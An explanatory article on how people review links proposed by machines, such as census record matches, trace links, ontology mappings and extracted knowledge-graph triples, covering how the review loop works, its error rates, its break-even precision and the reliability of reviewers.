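# Human review of links proposed by machines: how the loop works, how it fails and how reliable reviewers are

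## What a reviewer of proposed links does

A *proposed link* is a relationship between two items that a machine has suggested and no person has yet accepted or rejected, for example that two records describe the same patient. The *reviewer* is the person who accepts, rejects or corrects it. Statistical offices, hospitals, software teams, fingerprint bureaus and Wikipedia all use some form of this review, mostly because machines make too many mistakes to work alone and there is too much material for people to work through without them.

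Suppose two hospitals merge and want a single list of patients. A program compares their registers and proposes 1,000 pairs of records as the same person. In one pair, Catherine Marsh and Cathy Marsh have the same date of birth but different addresses. A clerk looks at each pair and accepts or rejects it. Accepting a false pair gives two people one medical history, and rejecting a true pair leaves one patient with two incomplete files. *Quality assessment in data linkage* (Doidge, Christen and Harron, 2021) calls these outcomes merging and splitting. *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records* (2025) describes a real review of Lao patient records. A comparison of birth date, sex and village flagged 5,740 of 20,433 records as potential matches, and three reviewers went through them.

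Other fields have the same task under other names. In software engineering it is part of requirements tracing (recording which test or piece of code corresponds to which requirement). *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, by Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, describes tools that return candidate links for an analyst to vet one by one. In ontology matching, the links are between concepts from two ontologies (formal vocabularies of a field). *Crowd-OM* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2026) presents a system in which annotators mark each pair of concepts "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent". Anyone joining two knowledge graphs (databases of entities and the relations between them) has to make the same decision about the concepts the graphs share. A fingerprint examiner who submits an unknown print to a search system gets back a ranked list of similar prints and decides which,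 if any, came from the same person, as *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) explains. On Wikipedia, a program called AddLink picks out a phrase in an article and suggests another article to link it to. Gerlach, Miller and colleagues designed it so that an editor answers yes, no or skip, as described in *A Multilingual Entity Linking System for Wikipedia with a Machine-in-the-Loop Approach* (2021). The English edition extended AddLink to all newer registered editors on 3 September 2025, according to the *Product Analytics* page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' task tracker.

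### The steps of the loop

The work has six steps: propose, select, show, judge, store and learn. A well-documented example is the 2021 census of England and Wales, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) described in *Linkage methods for Census 2021 in England and Wales* (2022). The ONS had to pair census records with those of a follow-up survey to estimate how many people the census had missed.

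Two registers of 10,000 patients each make 100 million possible pairs, and nearly all of them join records of different people. A program therefore drops most pairs without a close comparison and scores the rest by how well names, birth dates and other details agree. Someone then has to choose which pairs a person will see. The ONS automatically accepted pairs that met strict rules and had no rival match, discarded low-scoring pairs that met none of the rules, and sent the rest to clerks. A decade earlier, Wang, Kraska and colleagues (2012) had divided the work similarly in *CrowdER*, with a coarse machine pass over all the data and online workers who verified only the most likely pairs.

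How well a reviewer can judge a link depends heavily on what the screen shows. Census clerks could open a person's alternative addresses, marital status and occupation, the rest of the household, and any image of the paper form. Doidge and colleagues argue that people can outperform a linkage algorithm only when they have enough evidence, or evidence that the algorithm lacked. If both records of Catherine Marsh are missing a birth date, the clerk can do no better than the program.

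For the hardest cases, the census system showed clerks an unmatched survey record beside the 15 most likely census records. This spared them a free search of the whole census, which Shipsey and Edwards (2021), in *Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy for 2021 Census*, call "by far the slowest matching process". Much of the time saved by any such system comes from replacing an open-ended search for a person with yes-or-no questions about whether two records belong to the same person.

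In practice, reviewers can usually give more than those two answers. A census clerk could refer a pair to an expert, and a Wikipedia editor who answers no can give a reason, such as that the link goes to the wrong article. The ONS also sent every pair through its clerical system twice and asked for a third opinion when the two decisions conflicted, so a stored decision could rest on three judgements.

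The system then stores the result. An accepted census pair joined the automatic matches. On Wikipedia, an accepted link goes live as an ordinary edit, and a database stores every answer, including rejections. In the last step of the loop, the system learns from the reviewers' decisions. The ONS used its clerks' matches to re-estimate how often names, birth dates and sex agree in true pairs, which changed the scores of pairs the clerks had not yet seen. Some systems skip or postpone this step. Gerlach and colleagues stored editors' answers so that later versions of the model could train on them.

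### Counting right and wrong decisions

Every proposed link is either true or false, and in the simplest case the reviewer either accepts or rejects it. That makes four outcomes. Say that 800 of the 1,000 proposed patient pairs are true, and that the clerk's decisions fall out like this:

| | Same person (true) | Different people (false) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk accepts | 760 | 60 | 820 |
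| Clerk rejects | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of links in a set that are true. Before review, the precision of the program's proposals, written *p*, is 800 out of 1,000, or 0.80. The precision of the links the clerk accepted is 760 out of 820, or about 0.93.

The *true acceptance rate*, *a*, is the probability that a reviewer accepts a proposed link that is true. The clerk accepted 760 of the 800 true links, so *a* = 0.95. The *false acceptance rate*, *b*, is the probability that a reviewer accepts a proposed link that is false. The clerk accepted 60 of the 200 false ones, so *b* = 0.30. A perfect reviewer would have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The *acceptance rate* is the share of all proposed links that the reviewer accepts, true or false. For the clerk it is 820 out of 1,000, or 82%.

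*Recall* is the share of all true links that a set contains. It cannot be calculated from the table, which omits the true pairs that the program never proposed. If 900 people are in both registers, the proposals contain 800 of the 900 true links, a recall of about 0.89. After review the figure is 760 out of 900, about 0.84. A clerk who may only accept or reject proposals can lower recall but not raise it. Shipsey and Edwards distinguish two ways in which the last stage of census matching could lose a true match. Either the list never displayed the right record, or it did and the clerk failed to pick it. In the patient example, the program missed 100 true links and the clerk rejected 40. The 100 are also harder to discover, since pairs with missing or inconsistent details rarely reach a reviewer. For that reason, Doidge and colleagues consider human review better at finding false links than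 missed ones.

The clerk doesn't see any of this table's columns while reviewing. Filling them in requires *reference answers*, a set of links whose truth someone, very often another reviewer, has settled independently. In *Designing An Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review Strategy*, Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026) call clerical review the "de-facto gold standard" for evaluating record linkage and add that its design is often informal. The three reviewers of the Lao records found 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 matches, and the study treated the 3,191 on which they all agreed as the truth. This convention is sensible, but it means that a pair accepted by two reviewers and rejected by the third was counted as a non-match.

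### What an acceptance rate hides

The acceptance rate is the one figure in this group that any system can read off its own logs, with no reference answers. People are therefore tempted to treat a high one as good news about the proposals, or about the reviewers. It combines three unknowns:

acceptance rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

For the patient registers that gives 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82. Very different situations produce the same 82%:

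| Situation | True / false proposals | True / false accepted | Acceptance rate | Precision of accepted links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk above | 800 / 200 | 760 / 60 | 82% | 93% |
| A clerk who accepts 82% of pairs at random | 800 / 200 | 656 / 164 | 82% | 80% |
| A faultless clerk and a slightly better program | 820 / 180 | 820 / 0 | 82% | 100% |
| A lenient clerk and a poor program | 500 / 500 | 490 / 330 | 82% | 60% |

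The acceptance rate is informative only when p is known from elsewhere. In 2021, Wikipedia's developers were looking for signs of careless editing and believed their model was about 80% accurate. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add a link* therefore lists accepting over 90% of suggestions as a possible warning sign. Their reasoning holds up to a point. With p = 0.80, an editor who accepts every true suggestion can pass 90% only by also accepting more than half of the false ones.

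Precision, p, varied by language. When Gerlach and colleagues had one experienced volunteer per language judge a sample of suggestions, p was 0.92 for Arabic and 0.70 for Czech. An Arabic editor who judged every suggestion correctly would accept about 92% and trigger the warning, while a Czech editor could accept all the correct suggestions and two thirds of the false ones without triggering it. Chance matters more in small batches. At p = 0.80, a faultless editor who reviews twenty suggestions will accept more than 90% of them about 7% of the time. The developers did not build the warning, but they did limit each editor to 25 tasks per day.

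### Why people are in the loop

The usual reason for human review is accuracy, as it was in the census. The ONS had raised the recall of its automatic methods from 70% to 90% on data from 2011, but the target was 99.75%. Loosening the program's threshold found more true pairs but pushed precision below its target of 99.90%. In 2019 the ONS and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, looked for a fully automatic alternative and found nothing better for these data. So in 2021 a team of 50 clerks made 22,527 of the 448,386 person matches, about 5%. These matches came disproportionately from areas where people are hard to count, and leaving them out would have biased the linked data as well as missing the recall target.

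This is good evidence for one well-run operation. Elsewhere, people often take the benefit for granted. Gal and Shraga (2022), in *Human's Role in-the-Loop*, say that reliance on human matchers rests on an "inherent assumption" that humans do it better, and ask whether the traditional division of labour should change. It has already begun to change in ontology matching. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to check uncertain links from the matching program. Earlier systems left this slow work to experts. Qiang and colleagues instead use large groups of online annotators, because matchers built on language models now find more candidate links than experts can validate.

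Accountability is a separate reason for human review, and it would still apply if the machines became much better. Dekhtyar and colleagues note that in the assurance of mission-critical software, an analyst "responsible for the assurance guarantees" has to validate whatever the tracing tool produces. The division of responsibility is even clearer in fingerprint work. According to *First impressions matter* (2025), no vendor has ever marketed a search system as able to determine the source of a partial print from a crime scene; the systems list candidates, and the examiner is responsible for the conclusion.

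Reviewers also produce training data. Doidge and colleagues cite experiments in which a few hundred human decisions, on pairs chosen because they were hard to classify, trained a program about as well as a full set of labelled examples. But Qiang and colleagues warn that a model can just as well learn incorrect knowledge from poor feedback. Wikipedia's designers also wanted reviewing to be an easy first task that would encourage newcomers to keep editing.

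A review can achieve one of these aims without another. An auditor may accept a signed list of links even if the person who signed it opened none of them, in which case the review has provided accountability on paper without making the links more accurate.

### Not examining, and examining but judging wrongly

A reviewer can let a false link through in two ways. One is *rubber-stamping*, which means accepting the proposal without examining the evidence for it. A clerk who does this with all 1,000 patient pairs has a = 1 and b = 1, so the accepted links are exactly as precise as the program's proposals.

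The other error is to examine the evidence and reach the wrong conclusion. Twins can share a surname, birth date, sex and postcode, and even a careful clerk may merge their records. A clerk may also reject a true pair because the patient married, moved house and changed her name between the two records. Shipsey and Edwards expected clerks to make most of the mistakes in census matching, partly because the work is repetitive and needs great concentration, and partly because nobody could give them definite rules. They point out that the office could have automated the decisions if it had such rules.

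The two failures can produce the same four numbers in the table of outcomes. The clerk may have studied all 1,000 pairs and misjudged 100 difficult ones, accepting 60 that were false and rejecting 40 that were true. Or the clerk may have accepted 300 typical pairs without reading them, including 60 false ones, and then caught every false pair among the other 700 but wrongly rejected 40 true ones.

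Logs of real reviews also don't show how carefully a reviewer checked a link. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *When a Link Suggestion is reverted*, an experienced Wikipedia editor complains of having removed the same link three times from an article about Cecil Duncan. The link led to a hockey association that existed from 1906 to 1909, but the article referred to a similarly named one from the 1940s. The newcomers who accepted the link may have clicked yes without opening the target article, or they may have opened it and been satisfied by a familiar name. A reviewer may also check only some of the evidence, as when a clerk compares the surname and birth date but stops before the address.

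The difference affects which changes would improve the review. A daily limit on tasks might slow down a clerk who skips the evidence, but it doesn't help a clerk who is comparing the records of twins and needs to see their full first names or a hospital number.

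## How systems propose links and choose which ones people see

A program narrows the set of possible record pairs, scores them and selects some for review before a clerk sees any. Each step changes the mix of true and false links the clerk sees, and each can lose true links.

### Narrowing the pairs

*Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) set out the method that much record linkage still follows. To avoid comparing every pair of records, programs usually use *blocking*, which sorts records into groups that share some value and compares only those within a group. The paper's example groups people by Soundex, a code that gives similar-sounding surnames the same letter and digits.

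To link two registers of 10,000 patients, a program might block on date of birth, which means comparing only pairs of records that share one. According to Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a widely used linkage program, two different people share a birth date about 0.01% of the time if their ages are spread evenly over some thirty years. About 10,000 of the 100 million possible pairs would then share a birth date by chance, which is a manageable number. But the program would never compare a true pair in which someone mistyped the date. With an error rate of 2%, Splink's sample figure, it would miss 18 of the 900 patients who are in both registers. A second pass that blocks on surname and postcode would recover those who had neither moved nor changed their name.

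*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) measured this trade-off in linking 114,230 US government contractors to their ultimate owners. Comparing only companies whose names shared a distinctive word cut the 6.5 billion possible pairs to 1.5 million and kept 68.7% of the true links. Combining seven blocking schemes kept 76.2% but left 13.1 million pairs to examine.

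Systems that match a name in a text to an entry in a knowledge base usually produce a ranked list of candidates. *DELICATE* (2025) reports how often such a list contained the right entry. On one dataset, the top 20 candidates included it for 82.2% of names, and the top 50 for 86.4%. On literary texts, which mention more obscure entities, the top 50 included it for only 69.9%. Shared names make the problem worse. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) retrieved five candidates at a time, but their knowledge base came to include over 300 entries called "Faculty of Law", one per university. They added a second search that compares the descriptions of entries with exactly the same name.

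### Scoring a pair

Fellegi and Sunter's score depends on two probabilities for each field. The *m* probability is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. Typing errors, marriages and house moves keep it below 1. The *u* probability is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people.

A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's *match weight*. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative, and a missing field adds nothing. Splink also adds a starting value, log₂(λ/(1 − λ)), where λ is the chance that a pair picked at random is a true match. Here is the calculation for Catherine Marsh and Cathy Marsh, with invented but plausible values of m and u:

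| Field | Result | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (900 true pairs in 100 million) | | | | −16.76 |
| Date of birth | agrees | 0.98 | 0.0001 | +13.26 |
| Surname | agrees | 0.90 | 0.005 | +7.49 |
| Sex | agrees | 0.99 | 0.5 | +0.99 |
| First name | disagrees | 0.90 | 0.01 | −3.31 |
| Address | disagrees | 0.70 | 0.001 | −1.74 |
| **Total** | | | | **−0.07** |

A total weight of M corresponds to a match probability of 2^M/(1 + 2^M), here about 49%. Each additional point doubles the odds. Agreement on the birth date is strong evidence, but it is added to a very low starting value because true matches are extremely rare.

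The result depends on how the program compares each field. Suppose it has a table of nicknames, and a name and its nickname turn up in 5% of true pairs but only one in 2,000 false pairs. The first names would then add 6.64 instead of subtracting 3.31, and the match probability would rise to 99.9%. Agreement on an uncommon surname also gets a larger weight than agreement on a common one, as Fellegi and Sunter showed.

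Adding the weights is valid only if the fields vary independently among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs, but fields often change together. When a patient marries and moves in with her husband, her surname and address both change, and the program counts this as two separate pieces of evidence against the match. Doidge and colleagues report that the ranking of pairs is fairly robust to wrong assumptions of this kind, but that interpreting the weights as probabilities requires stronger assumptions. The 49% for the Marsh records is therefore a better guide to their place in the queue than to the probability that they match.

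### The two thresholds

Fellegi and Sunter allowed three decisions about a pair: link, non-link and *possible link*, which a person has to review. The user first sets limits on two error rates, the share of false pairs that the program may link and the share of true pairs that it may discard. The program sorts all the patterns of agreement and disagreement by m/u, from highest to lowest. It links patterns from the top of the list until it reaches the first limit, and discards patterns from the bottom until it reaches the second. Pairs with the remaining patterns go to review.

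Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer pairs undecided than theirs. Lahiri and Law (2015), in *Record Linkage*, restate this as sending the minimum number of pairs to clerical review. Fellegi and Sunter wanted that number low because manual linkage was expensive, and they doubted that a process that left many pairs undecided would be useful. The design is still in everyday use. Arizona's immunization registry software sorts possible duplicates into match, non-match and unsure, according to the Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide*.

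If the hospitals set their thresholds at weights of −3 and 7, or match probabilities of about 11% and 99%, the Marsh pair goes to the clerk. With the nickname table, the program would link it automatically. Most pairs are easier to decide. Real World Data Science's *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (2023) works through a pair that scores 94% and notes that most pairs score much closer to 0% or 100%.

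The first allowance is a share of all false pairs. The patient example has nearly 100 million of these, so even a rate of one in a million permits about 100 false links. The theorem minimises the number of pairs people have to judge, but it assumes they judge them correctly, so neither allowance covers the clerks' mistakes.

### Links that language models extract from text

A growing share of proposals comes from language models reading documents rather than from comparing records. The model writes out the relationships it finds as *triples* of subject, relation and object. For example, (CESM2, has component, CAM6) links a climate model to its atmospheric part. These proposals have no m and u, and systems check them against the text instead.

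Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, had a model extract 39,964 triples from 2,000 papers and supply a supporting passage for each. A first check dropped 11,050 triples that did not fit the graph's schema, its list of permitted entity types and relations. A second dropped 1,014 whose passage it could not find in the paper. A language model then rejected 4,573 because the passage did not support the triple, leaving 23,327. Three people had separately judged 1,000 of the raw triples. Of these, 631 passed every check, and a majority of the reviewers judged 625 of those correct.

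With the passage attached, a reviewer can read a sentence or two instead of a whole paper. Some evidence supports showing the passage. *Vetting automatically generated trace links* (Maro, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 33 participants in which the content of the linked items helped analysts more than information about their context.

Some pipelines end with human review. In *SSKG Hub*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 73 triples from a sustainability reporting standard and showed them to twelve experts beside the source text. The experts could keep, revise or delete each triple, and a senior expert made the final decisions, keeping 49, some after editing, and removing 24. Other pipelines leave much of the review to a language model. *LEC-KG* (2026) describes a system that retrieves sentences mentioning both entities in a triple, has a language model correct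 or reject the triple, and drops it permanently after three failed attempts.

The most elaborate example is MAGG, which *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues, 2026) calls a governed knowledge-graph pipeline. Its "domain experts" are language-model agents, not people. One agent extracts entities, another proposes relations between them, and a third attaches the supporting text. If an agent's confidence falls below 0.7, three agents vote on whether to keep the item, debating briefly if they disagree. In one case, the system proposed "Minimum Bayes-Risk" as a method used for machine translation, with a confidence of 0.62. The source said "Minimum Bayes-Risk decoding", so the proposal needed correcting more than rejecting. Triples that get through go to the agent responsible for their subject area, which approves, rejects, revises or escalates them and records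 the decision.

To test whether this improved the graph, Bykampadi and colleagues drew 120 triples from MAGG and from a baseline that inserted extracted triples without such review. Two annotators judged each triple against its source text without knowing which group it came from. They agreed on 85% of the judgements about whether the source supported the triple, and a third person resolved disagreements.

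| Group | Triples | Supported or partly supported |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the governed graph | 40 | 34 (85.0%) |
| Only in the baseline | 40 | 25 (62.5%) |
| In both | 20 | 17 (85.0%) |
| Revised before admission | 20 | 20 (100%) |

The governed pipeline leads by 22.5 points, though with 40 triples on each side, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 41 points. The result for revised triples is encouraging but comes from only 20 cases. The baseline's 62.5% also points to a weakness in MAGG, whose graph lacked those triples even though most had at least partial support. A separate test on 100 scientific abstracts from a standard benchmark found the same trade-off between precision and recall. Under strict matching, MAGG raised precision from 6.6% to 12.9% but lowered recall from 27.1% to 19.9%. The benchmark's reference answers are incomplete, which lowers both precision figures.

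### Choosing what goes to the front of the queue

Reviewers often have time for only part of the queue, so its order determines what they see. Take the 1,000 proposed patient pairs, of which 800 are true. Say the program gives 750 of them a match probability of 90% and the other 250 a probability of 50%, and that these figures are accurate. The clerk can review 200:

| Selection rule | True / false among the 200 reviewed | False links among the 800 not reviewed |
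|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain first | 100 / 100 | 100 |
| Most confident first | 180 / 20 | 180 |
| Random | 160 / 40 | 160 |
| Most consequential first | depends on which links matter most | depends on which links matter most |

A clerk who made no mistakes would accept 50% of the pairs under the first rule, 90% under the second and 80% under the third, even though the program and its proposals are the same.

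Showing people the most uncertain pairs first is the standard choice when their answers will train the program. *Entity Matching by Pool-based Active Learning* (2022) gives the reason: an expert's answer adds little when the program can already classify the pair easily. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which peaks at a match probability of 50%. *Low-resource Deep Entity Resolution with Transfer and Active Learning* (2019) describes a method that accepts the program's own answers on pairs it is sure about and divides the uncertain pairs equally between likely matches and likely non-matches. *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning* (2023), a literature review, explains that without such balancing people might label mostly non-matches. *The Battleship Approach to the Low Resource Entity Matching Problem* (2023) discusses another refinement, which is to favour pairs that are typical of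 many others. None of this helps with confident mistakes, because a pair that the program wrongly scores as a 99% match, such as the records of two twins, goes to the back of the queue.

*Most confident first* ordering gives reviewers many true links early, but the yield can then drop sharply. *Towards a Model of Analyst Effort for Traceability Research* (Dekhtyar, Hayes and Smith, 2011) uses the example of an invented tracing tool that returns 225 links, 45 of them true. The first 50 contain 25 true links, the next 130 contain none, and the last 45 contain the remaining 20. An analyst who stops during the 130 false links misses 20 of the 45 true ones.

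*Random* selection from the queue gives reviewers the same mix as the queue itself, so it is the natural way to estimate the precision of the proposals. Random selection from all possible pairs would give them very few true links. In the patient registers only about one pair in 111,000 is true, and *Skyblocking for Entity Resolution* (2018) reports that random samples of record pairs consist almost entirely of non-matches.

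*Most consequential first* ranks links by how much an answer would improve the results the data are used to produce. *Pay-as-you-go User Feedback for Dataspace Systems* (Jeffery, Franklin and Halevy, 2008) does this with the value of perfect information, a decision-theory measure of the expected benefit of knowing for certain whether a match is true. By this measure, there is little value in checking a doubtful link that no query uses or an important link that is almost certainly right. Among the corporate links that Gupta studied, the top 1% carried 77.4% of the contract value. How hard the links shown to reviewers are then depends on whether important links are also hard ones. They seem to be in Gupta's data, where one matching method found 67.3% of the links but only 60.1% of their total value.

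### Too many proposals or too few

Every program that proposes links has to trade false proposals against missed links. Requirements-tracing tools have traditionally aimed for high recall and left analysts to remove the false links, on the grounds that striking out a wrong link takes less time than searching two documents for a missing one.

Dekhtyar and colleagues define α as the effort of finding a true link by search divided by the effort of reading one proposal. An analyst working through a list with precision p reads on average 1/p proposals for every true link, so reading the list takes less effort than searching when p is greater than 1/α. If α is 10, a list that is 85% false is still worth reading. In another of their invented examples, 500 of 20,000 possible pairs are true links. One tool returns 5,000 links, 200 of them true, and another returns 6,000, 300 of them true. The longer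 list saves effort overall once α exceeds about 12.

This calculation counts only the analyst's time and assumes every judgement is correct. The longer list contains 5,700 false links. An analyst who wrongly accepts 5% of them adds 285 false links to the 300 true ones, so nearly half of the accepted links are wrong.

Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite policy in *FlowExtract*. Their program reads scanned maintenance flowcharts from a consumer-electronics factory and works out which boxes the arrows connect. It proposes a connection only when it has detected an arrowhead. Of the connections it proposed, 85.5% were right, but it found only 54.6% of all the connections in the charts. The researchers defend missing so many by citing research that people often accept wrong automated output without checking it enough, and that wrong items are harder to detect than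 missing ones. In their view, reviewers therefore do better adding missing connections to a reliable set than correcting a full set that contains errors.

They have not yet tested this with human operators, and their own sources don't all support the same conclusion. One finding they cite is that training can make people better at catching wrong output but does little to help them notice omissions. The argument is most convincing for flowcharts, where the reviewer has the whole drawing on the screen and can see a box that nothing leads to. Reviewers of record linkage have no such clue, because if the program fails to propose a link between Catherine and Cathy Marsh, the register just shows two patients.

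Whether to favour recall or precision also depends on how the links will be used. Doidge and colleagues would favour recall when tracing people who may have been exposed to an infectious disease, since later checks can exclude false links. They would favour precision when the links decide whom to contact about a sensitive health condition. For data with several uses, they recommend keeping the uncertain links and their weights so that each user can set a threshold.

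### Links that nobody proposes

Fellegi and Sunter treated the pairs that blocking excludes as implicit non-links and showed that excluding them raises the rate of missed matches above the rate the thresholds were set to allow. Later steps can't recover these matches, because a better scoring method still scores only the pairs it receives, and a program that learns only from reviewed pairs gets no examples of the missed ones.

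The loss can be large, as in the contractor data. In Gupta's benchmark, 3,222 of the 13,716 true links connect companies whose names have no distinctive word in common, as when HEICO owns Blue Aerospace. All seven blocking schemes together, including one that compared addresses and one that compared the meaning of names, proposed 6.8% of these links, so the rest never reached the matching step. To check whether the links were errors in the register, Gupta consulted the lists of subsidiaries that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filings confirmed 64.2% of the links tested, against 0.16% when he paired companies with the wrong parent's filing. Most of the links are therefore real, but the evidence for them is in neither record, so finding them takes an outside source such as the filings.

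Checks on extracted triples can have a similar effect. The schema check used by Acharya and colleagues removed 11,050 triples, and a language model judged 93.4% of them (about 10,300) to be correct according to the text. The check worked as intended, since the graph had no place for those relationships. But reviewers who see only the triples that pass cannot tell when the schema lacks a useful relation.

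When the program misses a link, tracing analysts can sometimes find it by searching the documents themselves, or the program may find the same relationship in another paper. In the climate graph, 11.0% of the distinct relationships drawn from the literature came from two or more papers. The other 89.0% each came from a single paper, so one extraction error would have been enough to leave any of them out.

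## What a review step adds, in numbers

A reviewer removes false links from the queue but rejects some true ones. Whether review improves the queue depends on the precision of the proposals (p), the reviewer's true acceptance rate (a) and the reviewer's false acceptance rate (b).

### Precision and recall after review

Of N proposals, pN are true, and the reviewer accepts a fraction a of them. The other (1 − p)N are false, and the reviewer accepts a fraction b of those. Divide the true accepted links by all the accepted links, and N cancels out:

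precision after review = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Review multiplies the odds that a link is true by a/b. For the clerk in the patient example, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.30, the factor is about 3.2. The proposals contained four true links for every false one, so the accepted links contain nearly thirteen, which is a precision of 93%. Precision rises whenever a is greater than b, however good the proposals were.

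Recall shrinks by the factor a:

recall after review = recall of the proposals × a

Precision alone is a poor test of whether a review was worthwhile, because any reviewer who accepts true links at a higher rate than false ones raises precision, even while discarding a large share of the true links.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

A fairer test counts wrong decisions of both kinds. If the hospitals accept every proposal, they make (1 − p)N errors, all of them false links. If a clerk reviews the proposals, the errors are the true links the clerk rejects, p(1 − a)N, plus the false links the clerk accepts, (1 − p)bN. Review leaves fewer errors when

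p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b < 1 − p

which simplifies to

p(1 − a) < (1 − p)(1 − b)

In words, the clerk must catch more false links than the number of true links he or she throws away. Here are the results for 1,000 proposals and the same clerk, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.30:

| p | Errors if all accepted | True links rejected | False links accepted | Errors after review | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
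| 0.70 | 300 | 35 | 90 | 125 | 88.1% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 92.7% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 45 | 30 | 75 | 96.6% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 47.5 | 15 | 62.5 | 98.4% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 49.5 | 3 | 52.5 | 99.7% |

At p = 0.70, the review cuts the errors from 300 to 125. At p = 0.95, it raises them from 50 to about 62, although precision improves to 98.4%. Errors rise in the second case because the clerk, though no worse at the job, has 950 true links to reject by mistake and only 50 false ones to catch.

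Setting the two sides of the condition equal gives the break-even precision:

break-even p = (1 − b) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b))

For this clerk the break-even is 0.70/0.75, or about 0.93. Near that level, wrong rejections matter much more than wrong acceptances. Training that lowered b, the share of false links accepted, from 0.30 to 0.10 would raise the break-even only to 0.947, while raising a, the share of true links accepted, from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise it to 0.986. A team with good proposals therefore gains more from teaching reviewers not to reject true links than from teaching them to be stricter.

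The p in these formulas is the precision of the links the reviewer sees, which can be far below that of the program's whole output. Suppose 950 of 1,000 links are true, but the program can single out 100 doubtful ones, of which only 60 are true. A clerk who reviewed all 1,000 would raise the total errors from 50 to about 62. A clerk who reviewed only the doubtful 100 would cut the errors among them from 40 to 15, and the total from 50 to 25. This assumes, optimistically, that the clerk judges doubtful links as well as any others. With a = 0.85 and b = 0.45 on the doubtful links, the total would still fall, but only from 50 to 37.

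### When one kind of error costs more

Counting errors treats a false link and a missing link as equally bad. Say instead that a false link costs k times as much as a missing one. Review then lowers the total cost when

p(1 − a) < k(1 − p)(1 − b)

If a hospital considers merging two patients' records five times as bad as splitting one patient's, k = 5, and the break-even precision for the same clerk rises from 0.93 to 0.986. At p = 0.95, the weighted error total is 250 if every link is accepted and 122.5 after review. Review cuts the total by about half, even though it adds about a dozen errors. At that precision, review lowers the total when k is above about 1.4.

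The reverse can happen when a missing link is the worse mistake, as in contact tracing for an infectious disease. With k = 1/5, the break-even drops to 0.74. At p = 0.80 the clerk still halves the errors, from 200 to 100, but 40 of those left are missing links, so the weighted total rises from 40 units to 52.

Review also takes the clerk's time. At p = 0.70 the clerk catches a false link about once in every five proposals, at p = 0.95 once in 29, and at p = 0.99 once in 143.

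Reviewers with similar error totals can differ a lot in the kind of error they make. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* compares several language models as reviewers of the same 259 doubtful links between mouse and human anatomy, of which 165 were true. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, had a = 0.994 and b = 0.678, so it rejected one true link and accepted about 64 false ones, for a total of about 65 errors. Qwen3-8b, a small open-weight model, had a = 0.764 and b = 0.175, so it rejected about 39 true links and accepted about 16 false ones, for a total of about 55. A hospital afraid of merged records would want a reviewer like Qwen3-8b, while an outbreak team might well prefer one like Gemini 1.5 Flash.

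### Simulated reviewers in ontology matching

Ontology-matching researchers have simulated reviewers to test how much reviewer error a matching program can tolerate. The simulated reviewer looks up each proposed link in the reference answers and gives the wrong reply with a fixed probability e. In that case a is 1 − e and b is e, so the break-even condition becomes p < 1 − e. A reviewer who errs 20% of the time does better than accepting every link only if fewer than 80% of the links shown are true.

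*Large-scale Interactive Ontology Matching* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2012) reports such a simulation with LogMap, a program that settles clear cases itself and asks a user about the rest. The simulation used *F-measure* as its score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On one pair of large biomedical ontologies, LogMap scored 0.83 alone and 0.88 with a simulated user who answered all 852 questions correctly. The score fell to 0.85 when 20% of the answers were wrong and to 0.84 when 30% were.

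A user with a 20% error rate improved the result on four of five pairs of ontologies and left the fifth unchanged. With a 30% error rate, every score was within 0.02 of LogMap's score without a user. The researchers concluded that interaction helps if the expert answers more than 70% of the questions correctly.

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), a yearly comparison of matching programs, has since repeated the test with other programs. Its interactive track began in 2013 and added users who make mistakes in 2015, and OAEI (2026) lists it again. *User validation in ontology alignment* (Li, Dragisic and colleagues, 2019) analyses the results for 2015 to 2018, and *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) gives recent ones. The table shows F-measures on the anatomy task, which links an ontology of the adult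 mouse (2,744 concepts) to one of the human body (3,304 concepts).

| Program and year | Links a perfect user judged | No user | 0% error | 10% error | 20% error | 30% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML, 2018 | 240 | 0.941 | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.939 | 0.929 |
| LogMap, 2025 | 1,164 | 0.880 | 0.912 | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.873 |
| ServOMBI, 2015 | 1,128 | 0.752 | 0.763 | 0.71 | 0.659 | 0.597 |
| JarvisOM, 2015 | 7 | 0.169 | 0.755 | 0.684 | 0.601 | 0.493 |
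| XMap, 2018 | 35 | 0.895 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
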